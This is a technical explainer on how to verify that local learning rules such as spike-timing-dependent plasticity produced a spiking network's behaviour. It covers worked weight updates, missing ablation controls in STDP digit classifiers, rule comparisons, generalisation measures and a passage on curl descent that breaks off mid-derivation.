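# Verifying that local learning rules such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity produced the intended behaviour

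## How local learning rules work and what there is to verify

A local learning rule trains a neural network by changing each connection according to signals available at that connection. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. Training changes the weights until the network does what its designers want. Under a local rule, the change to a weight depends on the activity of the two connected units, and sometimes on one further signal, such as a reward, sent to the whole network. The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which neuroscientists established experimentally in the late 1990s and engineers have since built into software and chips.

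No single connection holds information about the purpose of the whole network. Verifying a local learning rule therefore means checking that a very large number of small, separate changes added up to the intended behaviour, that the rule caused this behaviour, and that the behaviour will survive further learning.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Much of the vocabulary comes from biology. A synapse is a connection from a sending (presynaptic) neuron to a receiving (postsynaptic) neuron. In a spiking neural network, neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes, and both the timing and the frequency of these spikes can carry information.

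A common unit in these networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Podobas (2026), in *Syn2Logic*, a system that turns written descriptions of neurons into chip designs, uses a simple version of it in a chip for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry:

τ · dV/dt = −V + I − J

Here V is the membrane potential, a running total of recent input. I is the current from incoming spikes and J is the inhibition from other neurons. The time constant τ, 10 ms on this chip, sets how fast V decays. Without input, V falls to about 37% of its value in 10 ms. When V exceeds 1, the neuron fires and V returns to 0. Each incoming spike adds to I an amount proportional to the weight of its synapse, and I fades within a few milliseconds. Two spikes that arrive close together can therefore make a neuron fire when the same two spikes 30 ms apart would not.

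The neurons on this chip sit in groups of 14, and when one fires, it inhibits the others in its group so strongly that, in effect, the winner takes all. This inhibition, J, involves no learning, but it contributes substantially to the network's behaviour by pushing different neurons to specialise in different inputs. Any test of whether the learning rule produced that behaviour has to account for the inhibition.

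### What backpropagation needs that a synapse lacks

Backpropagation, the standard training method, starts from a loss function: a single number, such as the total error on the training examples, that training should reduce. It computes how each weight affects that number and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sets out the steps for a network with two hidden layers between input and output. Let e be the error, the network's output minus the correct output. The corrections for the two hidden layers are

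δ₂ = (W₃ᵀ e) × f′(a₂)

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀ δ₂) × f′(a₁)

W₂ and W₃ are the weights leading into the second hidden layer and the output layer, and ᵀ means the signal passes through them in reverse. The term f′(a) is the slope of each unit's response at its current input. Each weight then changes in proportion to −δ for the receiving unit times the activity of the sending unit.

That last multiplication is local, but δ is not, because for a weight in the first layer it depends on the output error and the weights of both layers above, none of which is present at the synapse. Nøkland gives three reasons the method is biologically implausible: the feedback path needs the same weights as the forward path, the network needs separate phases for working and for learning, and the error has to travel back layer by layer as a second signal.

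*NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks, describes two more difficulties that arise in these networks. The first is that a spike either happens or does not, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. Researchers get round this with a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in for the derivative of a spike. The second is that a neuron's present state depends on its past, so backpropagation has to run back through time as well as through layers. The usual version stores the network's state at every time step, so its memory use grows with the length of the input.

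Gradient descent guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the loss. Many local learning rules lack even this guarantee because they have no loss function.

### One STDP update, worked through

Most local learning rules derive from a proposal the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) describes it this way: if the firing of neuron A regularly contributes to the firing of neuron B, the connection from A to B should strengthen. Local rules that strengthen connections between units active together are called Hebbian learning. The popular slogan "neurons that fire together wire together" leaves out the order of firing, which matters because A can only contribute to B's firing by firing first. STDP takes this order into account, strengthening a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakening it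 when the order is reversed.

The version on Podobas's telemetry chip is soft-bounded pair STDP. Each synapse stores its weight w and two traces, which are fading records of recent spikes: x for the sending neuron and y for the receiving neuron. A spike adds 1 to the trace of the neuron that fired, and each trace then decays by the factor exp(−t/6) over t milliseconds. The weight changes only at a spike:

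when the sending neuron fires, w becomes w − A₋ · y · w

when the receiving neuron fires, w becomes w + A₊ · x · (1 − w)

The constants are A₊ = 0.04 and A₋ = 0.016, and the 1 in the second line is the maximum weight. The full rule also multiplies each change by a gate between 0 and 1 that turns learning on and off. We assume here that the gate is fully on.

Suppose the weight is 0.3, both traces start at zero, and the sending neuron fires first. Its trace x jumps to 1, then decays to exp(−3/6), about 0.607, by the time the receiving neuron fires three milliseconds later. The weight rises by 0.04 × 0.607 × 0.7, about 0.017, to 0.317. If the receiving neuron fires first instead, its trace y jumps to 1 and decays to 0.607 by the time the sending neuron fires three milliseconds later. The weight then falls from 0.3 by 0.016 × 0.607 × 0.3, about 0.003, to 0.297.

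The size of the change depends strongly on the spacing between the spikes. With 30 ms between them, the rise would be about 0.0002. The change also depends on the current weight, because the rule is "soft-bounded", meaning that changes shrink as the weight nears the limit it is moving towards. At a weight of 0.9, the same 3 ms pairing adds only about 0.002 in the strengthening order and removes about 0.009 in the weakening order. If a synapse's spikes came equally often in both orders, at the same spacing, its weight would drift towards about 0.71, where the two changes cancel.

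Everything in these two lines is available at the synapse. Nothing in them refers to satellites, or to what an anomaly is.

### Adding a third signal

Plain STDP responds to any regularity in its input, useful or not. A three-factor rule adds a broadcast signal, such as reward or error, that scales the updates. The reward may come long after the spikes that led to it, so these rules usually use an eligibility trace, a slowly fading record at each synapse of the change that the spikes would have made. Caviglia and colleagues write the general form as Δw ∝ e · M, where e now stands for the eligibility trace and M for the broadcast signal.

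In the reward-modulated STDP that Podobas implements, spike timing changes only the eligibility trace. The trace decays with a time constant of one second, and when a reward R arrives, the weight changes by R times the remaining trace. With the constants in that version, a single pair of spikes 3 ms apart, in the order that strengthens the synapse, leaves a trace of about 0.0086. If a reward of 1 arrives a second later, the weight rises by about 0.003. If no reward arrives, the weight doesn't change. The rule doesn't distinguish pairings that led to the reward from those that didn't, so every pairing that still contributes to the trace affects the weight change.

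The third signal can be more elaborate than a plain reward. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule by Chung and Kozma that uses the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the network's estimates of future reward before and after the latest step, and γ discounts the later estimate. The signal is positive when the outcome is better than the network estimated. Because the signal depends on the quality of these estimates, a tester has to check them too. *TESS* (2025), which proposes another rule of this family, defines the third factor broadly enough to include the gradient of a loss function, which would bring the rule fairly close to backpropagation.

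### Feedback alignment and the disputed boundary

Feedback alignment is the most disputed case. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014) introduced it as a change to backpropagation that sends the error back through fixed random weights B instead of the transposed forward weights. The network still learns, because the forward weights adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Nøkland then sent the output error directly to every hidden layer, so that δ₁ = (B₁ e) × f′(a₁) and no layer needs the error from the layer above. A fully connected network trained this way reached 1.45% error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is close to what backpropagation achieves.

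It is only partly clear why learning with random feedback weights works. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) proves that the error falls to zero exponentially fast in two-layer networks with more parameters than they need. But the forward weights align with the random ones only under regularisation, an added constraint on training, so alignment cannot fully explain why learning succeeds in these networks.

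Researchers disagree about whether these methods are local. According to the 2021 analysis, random feedback removes the problem of non-locality. Nøkland calls the error signal "almost local", and Bredenberg and Savin (2023) mark the family as local in their table of algorithms in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*. Caviglia and colleagues are stricter. They allow a global signal only if no weight has to wait for a network-wide operation to finish, and direct feedback alignment has to wait for the network's output before it can send an error. Their table lists a spiking version of it under spatial locality but leaves its entry for that property blank. They do mark the property for methods that send back the correct answer, which is available from the start.

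The disagreement is about which signals to count as local, so better measurement of the algorithms would not settle it. *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* (2015) formally defines a local rule as a function of local variables, which must be specified first. On a chip, the designer's wiring determines these variables, but nobody has the full list for a brain, which is why Bredenberg and Savin call locality "a slippery concept". They accept a broadcast reward as local because dopamine and similar chemicals do spread diffusely through neural tissue. *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models* argues that the idea is so amorphous that many supposedly local algorithms make no clear biological prediction.

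The amount of information in the signal seems a better guide than the label "local". A reward is one number, the same for every synapse. In a digit classifier with ten outputs, feedback alignment sends ten numbers, and each hidden neuron receives its own random mixture of them. If "local" allows at most one broadcast signal, feedback alignment is not local. But it uses an output error, and hence has a loss function, so a tester can at least verify whether training reduced the loss.

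### Why people use local rules

Hardware is one reason to use local learning rules. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, store memory beside computation and have little support for communication across the whole chip. Backpropagation is poorly suited to them, so engineers typically train a spiking network elsewhere and copy it onto the chip. A local rule needs only information already stored at the synapse. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2023), a survey of models and circuits, proposes locality as a requirement for building physical learning circuits.

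The same property allows a device to keep learning after it leaves the laboratory, which matters where conditions change or the data cannot be sent elsewhere. The learning circuits take up chip area, and more complex rules need more of it. Podobas estimates that, in a 7 nm process, a tenth of a square millimetre has room for 1,655 pair-STDP synapses or 185 reward-modulated ones.

Neuroscientists use local learning rules because they want to know how brains learn, and a biological synapse can only use the signals that reach it. Unlike engineers, they also need a rule to agree with measurements of real synapses, so for them it can fail even if the network performs perfectly.

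Local rules also limit performance. Caviglia and colleagues report that networks trained with STDP work well only up to roughly five layers, and that on harder image sets they perform well below networks trained with surrogate gradients. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* reports that three-factor rules converge slowly.

### Four questions

"Did the learning rule work?" is really several questions, and they call for different evidence.

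A tester does not need a task to check whether the program or circuit implements the rule as written. Podobas drives a single synapse with a fixed schedule of spikes, records its weight at every step, and compares the results with those from a high-precision version. The implementation passes if the typical error stays within 5% of the range over which the weight moved. A simpler variant of pair STDP, with its weights clipped at a maximum, passed with eight bits after the binary point, while reward-modulated STDP needed twenty.

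Testers can check whether the trained network meets its specification, a statement of the intended behaviour precise enough to test. For example, a specification might require a detector to catch 90% of the anomalies in a given set of recordings. Testers usually work on a frozen network, one whose weights stay fixed during the test. Without a specification, they can score the network but can't determine whether the score is good enough.

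The learning rule may not be the only cause of the behaviour, since the starting weights, the wiring, the competition between neurons and the method of reading the output may also contribute. The standard way to separate these causes is ablation, which means removing or disabling one component to see what depended on it. Good behaviour does not by itself identify the rule behind it, because different learning rules can produce the same function, which is known as degeneracy.

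A system that passes a test may not keep behaving as intended if it learns online, meaning while it is in use, because new input may soon change the weights that were tested. One can try to prove limits on that change, or add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system during use and raises an alarm or switches it to a safe mode if it detects a problem.

The telemetry chip matched its simulation exactly, but that does not establish whether it detects anomalies well enough for a satellite. Podobas trained its 56 neurons with a single pass through 1,594 recorded segments, without labels, then switched learning off and tested it on 529 more. The physical board reproduced all 56,960 spikes of the simulated circuit. Yet the detector missed about 39% of the anomalies, and more than a third of its alarms were false. Its accuracy was 84.5%, but a detector that never raised an alarm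 would have scored about 79%, because anomalies made up only about 21% of the segments. Against 23 other unsupervised methods, it still came second on the benchmark's main ranking.

Even the perfect match needs careful interpretation, because it compares the board with a simulation of the same circuit, and that circuit only roughly approximates the equations. The board and the simulation both keep only five binary digits after the point, so a weight moves in steps of 1/32, or about 0.031. The two changes worked out above, 0.017 and 0.003, are both smaller than one step, so for an isolated pair of spikes, rounding determines whether the weight moves at all. Podobas also found that one component of the written model, a firing threshold meant to adapt to each neuron's activity, has no effect at this precision, so removing it would not change any spikes.

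It is also unclear how much of the detector's performance came from STDP. Podobas used labels after training to sort the neurons into "normal" and "anomaly" groups, and that sorting could extract something useful even from neurons with random weights. Measuring STDP's contribution would require running the same network and the same sorting with the rule switched off from the start. Learning was also off during the test, so the scores apply only to a network with fixed weights and don't indicate how the detector would behave after a month in orbit with the rule still running.

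## What the accuracy of an STDP-trained digit classifier shows

It is unclear how much of the performance of Podobas's telemetry detector came from STDP. The same is true of the best-known demonstration of the rule, Diehl and Cook's (2015) handwritten digit classifier, described in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. It classifies 95% of the MNIST test images correctly, and later researchers have often reused its design. STDP is only one of the parts that produce this accuracy, and Diehl and Cook did not remove the parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

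### How the network learns

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, and each pixel drives one input neuron. The brighter the pixel, the faster its neuron fires, up to 63.75 spikes per second. The pixel sets only the average rate, and individual spikes come at random times, so the same image produces a different pattern of spikes each time the network sees it. Each showing lasts 350 ms, followed by 150 ms with no input so that voltages and currents can settle. If the network responds with fewer than five spikes, the program raises the maximum input rate by 32 spikes per second and shows the image again, repeating this until the network produces at least five.

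Every input neuron connects to every neuron in an excitatory layer, which Diehl and Cook varied in size from 100 to 6,400 neurons. STDP trains only these connections, which number about five million in the largest network. Each excitatory neuron also has an inhibitory partner. When the excitatory neuron fires, its partner fires too and suppresses all the other excitatory neurons, so the first neuron to respond to an image tends to be the only one that does.

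Diehl and Cook use adaptive thresholds to keep a few neurons from winning most of the images. The voltage at which a neuron fires is a base value plus a term θ, which rises each time the neuron spikes and then decays slowly enough to carry over from one image to the next. A neuron that has won many images therefore needs stronger input to win again, which makes it easier for other neurons to win.

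The learning rule acts when an excitatory neuron fires. Each of its incoming weights then changes by

Δw = η · (x − x_tar) · (w_max − w)^μ

Here x is again the input neuron's trace, η is the learning rate, and μ sets how strongly the change shrinks as the weight nears its maximum, w_max. A weight increases if its input's trace is above the target x_tar and decreases if the trace is below it. The winning neuron's weights therefore move towards the image that made it fire. After training, Diehl and Cook drew each neuron's 784 weights as a picture, and these looked like typical digits.

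They compare this process to k-means, a standard method that sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. *Bayesian Computation Emerges in Generic Cortical Microcircuits through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, an earlier paper that used the same digits, makes the comparison more formal by treating STDP as a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning examples to clusters and adjusting the clusters to fit. Caviglia and colleagues say that STDP has been proven to approximate this procedure in winner-take-all circuits. The winner-take-all condition matters because competition between neurons assigns the examples and STDP adjusts the clusters, so neither is likely to work well alone.

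### Labels and accuracy

The learning rule has no term for which digit an image shows, and the network receives no labels during training. After training, Diehl and Cook set the learning rate to zero, freeze each neuron's threshold, and present the training set once more. They label each neuron with the digit to which it responds most. To classify a new image, they average the firing of the neurons under each label and choose the label with the highest average.

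This readout has no weights to tune, but it uses the labels of the training set. A mechanism other than STDP set the frozen thresholds, which differ from neuron to neuron. The reported accuracy therefore depends on the learning rule, the competition, the thresholds and the labelling together.

| Excitatory neurons | Training images shown | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 82.9% |
| 400 | 180,000 | 87.0% |
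| 1,600 | 420,000 | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 900,000 | 95.0% |

Larger networks do better because they can store a greater number of typical digits. Diehl and Cook expect accuracy to level off at around 95–97%, the range that simple matching against stored examples achieves on these images. However, the larger networks in the table also trained for longer, and Diehl and Cook adjusted the thresholds and the strength of inhibition for each size, while keeping the settings of the STDP rule the same.

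"Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity" (Diehl and Cook, 2015) also reports similar accuracy with four versions of STDP and presents this as a sign of robustness. It is robust in the sense that matters to an engineer who wants a working classifier. But because different rules lead to similar accuracy, which is a case of degeneracy, a tester can't use the accuracy to identify which rule produced it.

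Diehl and Cook ran none of the four controls that would isolate what STDP contributes. The most direct is a run with STDP off from the start, which would leave the excitatory neurons with fixed random weights. The telemetry detector also lacked this control. Training a fresh readout, such as a linear classifier, on that untrained network would measure how much its activity already reveals about the digit. Holding the thresholds constant would measure what their adaptation adds. Shuffling the spike times that STDP uses, while keeping the number of spikes the same, would test whether timing matters. There are published results for controls similar to some of these, mostly on other networks.

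### Random weights and fresh readouts

Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, built a spiking network with 5,000 hidden neurons, each connected to a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The hidden weights were random and fixed, and the readout layer learned through a form of STDP that uses labels. The network scored 98.2% on MNIST, and 98.6% when the random weights formed Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. Both scores beat Diehl and Cook's 95%, although the hidden layer had learned nothing. A linear readout attached directly to the pixels, with no hidden layer, scored 91.9%, the same as Diehl and Cook's network of 1,600 neurons.

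STDP could still have helped Diehl and Cook's network despite these results. Illing and colleagues trained some 50,000 readout weights with labels, whereas Diehl and Cook gave each neuron a single label. With such a weak readout, random weights would probably do much worse than 98%, and the digit-like pictures are direct evidence that STDP changed the weights in a useful direction. But the 95% accuracy doesn't show how much STDP contributed.

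Illing and colleagues also tested whether features learned by local rules are better than random ones. In fully connected, non-spiking networks, a Hebbian method called sparse coding reached about 96% on MNIST, but random weights overtook it once the hidden layer was large. When each hidden unit was connected to only a patch of the image, the two tied at 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, sparse coding scored 50.2%, random weights 52.0% and random Gabor filters 55.6%. A tester who had looked only at the sparse-coding network could easily have credited its score, which was well above chance, to the local rule.

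*Learning without gradient descent encoded by the dynamics of a neurobiological model* (2021) describes an even more extreme case, a recurrent network with no training phase. The researchers stimulated the network once with each digit, let STDP change its weights, and classified the digit from the pattern of changes. With 200 neurons, this method reached 96.49% accuracy. STDP acted as a fixed transformation of the input, producing similar weight changes for similar digits, and the network did not have to accumulate anything from one example to the next.

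Comparing scores before and after training is an easier check, but it is less conclusive than it can look. In *Deep Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019), training a layer with reward-modulated STDP raised its accuracy from about 10% to about 90%, with almost identical results in four settings. A reward rule requires each answer to be marked right or wrong during training, so the output neurons must have assigned classes from the start, and with random initial weights their answers are random. The rise therefore shows that the rule trained the output layer, but not how much of the 90% was already available in the layer's input. A fresh readout of that input would measure this.

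The most complete set of these controls comes from a non-spiking network. Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, trained a four-layer vision network on CIFAR-10 with several local rules and no labels. The network scored 80.1% with a linear classifier, and the same architecture with no learning scored 61.4%. A new classifier trained from scratch on the finished network scored within 0.3 points of the original. A much simpler readout, which picks the class with the nearest average, scored 78.3%, so the high score does not depend on one particular readout.

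The classifier scores 70.1 points above the 10% expected from guessing. The untrained architecture and its readout supply 51.4 of those points, and local learning supplies 18.7. Fatan Serj and colleagues' conclusion that the plasticity rules are responsible for most of the gain therefore depends on the baseline used. The 18.7 points are still a solid result, and a tester can attribute them to learning with some confidence. Labels had an indirect influence, because the researchers chose the network's settings by its accuracy on labelled validation images.

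None of these studies tests Diehl and Cook's own network with fixed random weights while keeping their labelling. *BindsNET*, a public software library for spiking networks, includes a slightly simplified version of the network, so running this control would require little more than setting the learning rate to zero.

### Competition and thresholds

Researchers have done more to test the competition between neurons. *An Unsupervised STDP-based Spiking Neural Network Inspired By Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained a related network with an extra layer that detects local features. The network reached 97.9% on MNIST with the same kind of voting as Diehl and Cook's. Removing the inhibition between neurons while leaving STDP in place reduced accuracy to 28.26%. Replacing the inhibition with softmax, a function that exaggerates the lead of the strongest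 signal, raised it to 78.16%.

STDP learns poorly without competition or with the wrong kind. Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to learning, because inhibition also affects the neuron responses that determine the predicted digit. Training with inhibition and testing without it, or the reverse, could separate the two effects.

There is less evidence on thresholds. Dong and colleagues removed their adaptive threshold only together with the inhibition and a third mechanism, so its own effect remains unknown. *Controlled Forgetting* (2019) uses a constant threshold, found by search, but adds another mechanism to encourage neurons that rarely fire, which has much the same effect as an adaptive threshold. *Neuronal Competition Groups with Supervised STDP for Spike-Based Classification* (2024) gives each neuron two thresholds, an adaptive one to regulate competition during learning and a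 fixed one for making decisions. This worked better than a single adaptive threshold for both. The result is relevant to Diehl and Cook's network, where the thresholds from training still affect every test answer. None of these studies held the thresholds constant in an otherwise unchanged Diehl and Cook network.

### Does spike timing matter?

Randomly shuffling the input spike times within a showing, before the spikes reach this network, would have no effect. The spikes already come at random times, so the shuffle would only produce another equally likely pattern for the same image. A useful shuffle has to break the link between input and output spikes inside the learning rule, for example by giving STDP a trace from a different moment of the same showing. None of the studies named here ran this control.

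Indirect evidence suggests that precise spike timing matters little. Diehl and Cook showed the whole test set to the same trained network ten times, with new random spike times for each run, and accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. They also had excitatory neurons sum their input over 100 ms, instead of the 10 to 20 ms typical of biological neurons, because this gave a better estimate of firing rates and much higher accuracy. An earlier network by Querlioz and colleagues, which Diehl and Cook list at 93.5% accuracy, used a rule in which the weight change does not depend on the exact delay between spikes.

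The trace x therefore probably serves mainly as an estimate of how bright a pixel is. The rule would be spike-timing-dependent in form, but the network would be learning from firing rates. If so, the 95% accuracy is little evidence about whether STDP can learn from the order of spikes.

Other details of the rule do affect accuracy. *An Efficient Software-Hardware Design Framework for Spiking Neural Network Systems* (2020) simplified the network for hardware. With weight changes proportional to the weight, the simplified network lost about 3.8 percentage points at 400 neurons compared with the original. A full hardware version with constant weight changes and 8-bit numbers lost 8.12 points at 100 neurons and 2.82 at 400. The reduced precision made little difference, so the constant step was probably responsible. The robustness that Diehl and Cook found across their four rules therefore has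 limits.

### Comparing STDP rules on one platform

A shared platform should make learning rules easier to compare, since everything except the rule can stay the same. Maskeen and Lashkare (2025) built one called nervos, described in *A Unified Platform to Evaluate STDP Learning Rule and Synapse Model*. Its network connects 784 inputs directly to a layer of competing output neurons with adaptive thresholds. They trained it on only 100 images to classify five digits, or 200 images to classify seven or ten, and tested it on 1,500.

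| Digits to tell apart | Guessing | Conventional STDP | Sine-shaped STDP | Cosine-shaped STDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 92.73% | 86.40% | 25.72% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 87.32% | 80.44% | 17.60% |
| 10 | 10% | 76.27% | 69.86% | 13.45% |

The conventional rule is ordinary pair STDP. The sine-shaped rule strengthens a synapse only if the output spike follows the input spike within a limited time. The cosine-shaped rule strengthens the synapse whenever the two spikes are close together, in either order. A fourth rule can only weaken synapses, so Maskeen and Lashkare used it as an occasional supplement to the others and did not score it separately. They take the results as a sign that causal order matters.

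However, the rules were not compared from the same starting weights. Every weight started at its maximum under the conventional and sine-shaped rules. Under the cosine-shaped rule the weights started at random, because they would hardly have changed if they had all started at the maximum. Maskeen and Lashkare warn that random starting weights may leave some neurons without a connection good enough to learn from, so the near-chance scores could come from the rule, the starting weights or both. The scores are also not evidence against order-free rules in general, since Dong and colleagues list a network with symmetric STDP and a supervised final stage at 96.7% on MNIST.

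Further experiments can control for a confound like this. *Acquisition of Visual Features Through Probabilistic Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2016) introduced a rule that did better than the classic one but also left more weights switched on, which might have explained the advantage. The researchers ran ten more experiments with different ratios of strengthening to weakening, so that they could compare the rules with equal numbers of weights switched on, and the new rule still did better. The equivalent for nervos would be to run all the rules from the same random weights.

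Maskeen and Lashkare also compared three models of the synapse. An ideal synapse can take any weight, a linear one has a limited number of evenly spaced states, and a non-linear one imitates measurements from a memristor, an electronic component that stores a weight as its conductance. Accuracy on five digits was 92.73% with the ideal synapse, 91.67% with the linear one and 91.07% with the non-linear one. The first two networks had 80 output neurons and the third had 60, so the last drop can't be attributed to the component alone. On ten digits, the ideal and linear versions scored 76.27% and 74.46% with 160 neurons each, and the non-linear one scored 71.20% with 120. The learning rate also varied between the models. The evidence that limiting the number of states lowers accuracy by one or two points seems reasonably good, but the evidence that non-linearity lowers it further is weaker.

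They also report that nervos learns faster than two conventional networks trained by backpropagation on the same 100 images. But those networks trained for ten passes in batches of 64, which amounts to only 20 weight updates, probably too few for them to do well.

### Generalisation

High test accuracy shows that a network can classify images it has not trained on. In *Characterization of Generalizability of Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity Trained Spiking Neural Networks*, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2021) measure how far accuracy drops from training images to test images, which they call the generalisation error, in a 6,400-neuron network with Diehl and Cook's architecture.

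Additive, multiplicative and logarithmic STDP differ in how a weight's current size affects its next change. In additive STDP, it has no effect. In multiplicative STDP, weakening grows in proportion to the weight. In logarithmic STDP, weakening grows more slowly than in the multiplicative rule once a weight is large, so a few weights can become very strong. With the ratio of strengthening to weakening set to 0.9 for all three, the gap between training and test accuracy was 8.6 percentage points for the additive rule, 6.5 for the multiplicative and 5.7 for the logarithmic. Their test accuracies were much closer, at 88.10%, 88.87% and 89.26% respectively. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, the logarithmic rule again had the smallest gap, at 10.02 points compared with 13.87 for the additive rule.

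To explain the differences, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay treat the weights during training as a path with random jumps. Such a path has a Hausdorff dimension, a measure of its roughness, and earlier work on gradient descent had linked a lower dimension to a smaller gap. They estimate an upper bound on this dimension, the Blumenthal–Getoor index, from the weight changes alone, which is useful to a tester because it requires no test images. When they varied one setting at a time, the index and the gap rose and fell together for each rule. The match was looser between rules. For example, one multiplicative network had a higher index than one logarithmic network (1.512 against 1.352) but a smaller gap (6.3 points against 6.8).

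They then searched for settings of the logarithmic rule that minimise the index. The gap fell from 5.79 points to 3.17, but test accuracy also fell, from 91.41% to 90.65%. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which dropped from about 97.2% to 93.8%. The gap narrowed only because the network did worse on its training images. The same search on the additive rule cut the gap from 8.29 to 4.61 points and raised test accuracy from 88.68% to 89.77%.

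A network that guessed at random would have almost no gap between training and test accuracy, so a small gap is not a goal in itself. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the measurements don't cover digits in an unfamiliar style or slightly altered images. For slightly altered images, one would want a formal robustness bound.

### Local rules against surrogate gradients

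Most of these comparisons are weakened by differences in networks, readouts and amounts of training. Caviglia and colleagues built their NeuroTrain benchmark, released in May 2026, to remove such differences. The software separates learning rules from networks and runs every compatible combination. Their published run covers fully connected, recurrent and convolutional networks on eight datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness as spikes. Each experiment ran for 20 passes through the data, with ten trials to find good settings, and the whole run took about 850 GPU-hours.

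The result is a grid of test accuracies for each method, network and dataset. Caviglia and colleagues call it a snapshot and say it is not a definitive ranking. This caution is justified, because ten trials may be enough for a method with two settings but too few for one with eight. Some implementations are also the team's own interpretation of published descriptions, and the methods did not always run on the same network. E-prop, a three-factor method, used a single recurrent layer of 512 units wherever the other methods had several hidden layers.

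Individual studies give some idea of how far local rules trail ordinary backpropagation in non-spiking networks, but not how far they trail surrogate gradients. On MNIST the gap is almost gone. Illing and colleagues' spiking network with random Gabor filters scored 98.6%, against 98.8% for backpropagation in a non-spiking network of the same size. That small gap reflects how easy MNIST is more than how well local learning works, so Illing and colleagues recommend harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, Fatan Serj and colleagues' local rules finished 5.7 points behind a backpropagation-trained network with the same number of parameters. Dong and colleagues' STDP network scored 97.9% on MNIST but only 42.36% on CIFAR-10, about one point above the 41.1% that Illing and colleagues' linear readout got from the raw pixels.

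Shared conditions can also put rules like Diehl and Cook's at a disadvantage. All the networks in NeuroTrain use a standard leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But STDP depends heavily on the rest of the network. Dong and colleagues' accuracy, for example, fell to 28.26% without inhibition. Running STDP in a network designed for gradient training could make the rule look worse than it is, while giving it its own inhibition and thresholds would again make it unclear which part of the network produced the score. A fair benchmark would need to test the rule in both settings, and to run each network again with learning switched off.

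## A network whose learning follows no loss function

NeuroTrain's grid includes both surrogate-gradient methods and local rules. Many of the local rules, including the STDP in Diehl and Cook's classifier, have no loss function, so a tester has less information to check them with.

A loss function gives the tester a stated target. If the loss is the squared error on a set of examples and it reaches zero, the network gives the right answer on all of them. Until then, its value measures progress. A loss also gives a reason to expect training to settle. In gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with very small steps, each weight w moves at the rate dw/dt = −∂L/∂w, so the loss L changes at the rate

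dL/dt = −Σ (∂L/∂w)²

This is negative whenever any weight is moving, so the squared error keeps falling and the weights can't return to an earlier state. Because the error can't fall below zero, the movement normally dies out. Control engineers call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function. The weights may still settle on a poor solution. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, also depend on the loss, because they usually assume that training has minimised a known one.

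Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, study networks that have a clear target and a measurable error. Their learning does not follow the gradient of the error or of any other function, so gradient descent gives no reason to expect it to settle.

### Reversing some of the updates

The networks have an input layer, a hidden layer and a single output, and they learn to match a fixed "teacher" network with the same layout. Curl descent computes the same updates as backpropagation but reverses their sign for every connection that leaves certain neurons. Those reversed updates increase the error, while the rest reduce it.

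Curl descent is motivated by biology. In experiments, the same local signals strengthen some synapses and weaken others, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism that coordinates the signs of these changes. Curl descent is a way to study mixed signs in isolation, but it is not strictly local, because it keeps backpropagation's error signal.

The smallest such network has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output, equal to w₁w₂x. If the teacher multiplies its input by s, and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is L = ½(s − w₁w₂)². Gradient flow gives

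dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Reversing the sign for the hidden neuron's outgoing connection changes the second line to

dw₂/dt = −w₁(s − w₁w₂)

These new equations are not gradient flow on any smooth function. If they were gradient flow on such a function V, called a potential, dw₁/dt would equal −∂V/∂w₁ and dw₂/dt would equal −∂V/∂w₂. Differentiating the first by w₂ and the second by w₁ would then give the same result, −∂²V/∂w₁∂w₂, because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. Under ordinary gradient flow, both cross-derivatives equal s − 2w₁w₂. With the reversed sign, one is s − 2w₁w₂ and the other is −(s − 2w₁w₂). These are equal only along the curve w₁w₂ = s/2, so no potential exists. Ninou and colleagues prove the same for larger networks that mix the two signs.

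The name "curl" comes from the mathematics of flows, where it refers to the part of a flow that rotates instead of running downhill.

### How excitation and inhibition produce the same effect

This can happen without anyone deliberately reversing a sign. In most models of the brain, each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Ninou and colleagues show that this constraint is enough to rule out a potential in a network whose neurons all learn by the same Hebbian rule.

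Suppose neuron A receives one connection from an excitatory neuron E and another from an inhibitory neuron I. Each connection grows in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, and decays slowly. If the connections are weak, each neuron's activity is roughly its external input plus small contributions from its neighbours. The external inputs to E and I are f_E and f_I.

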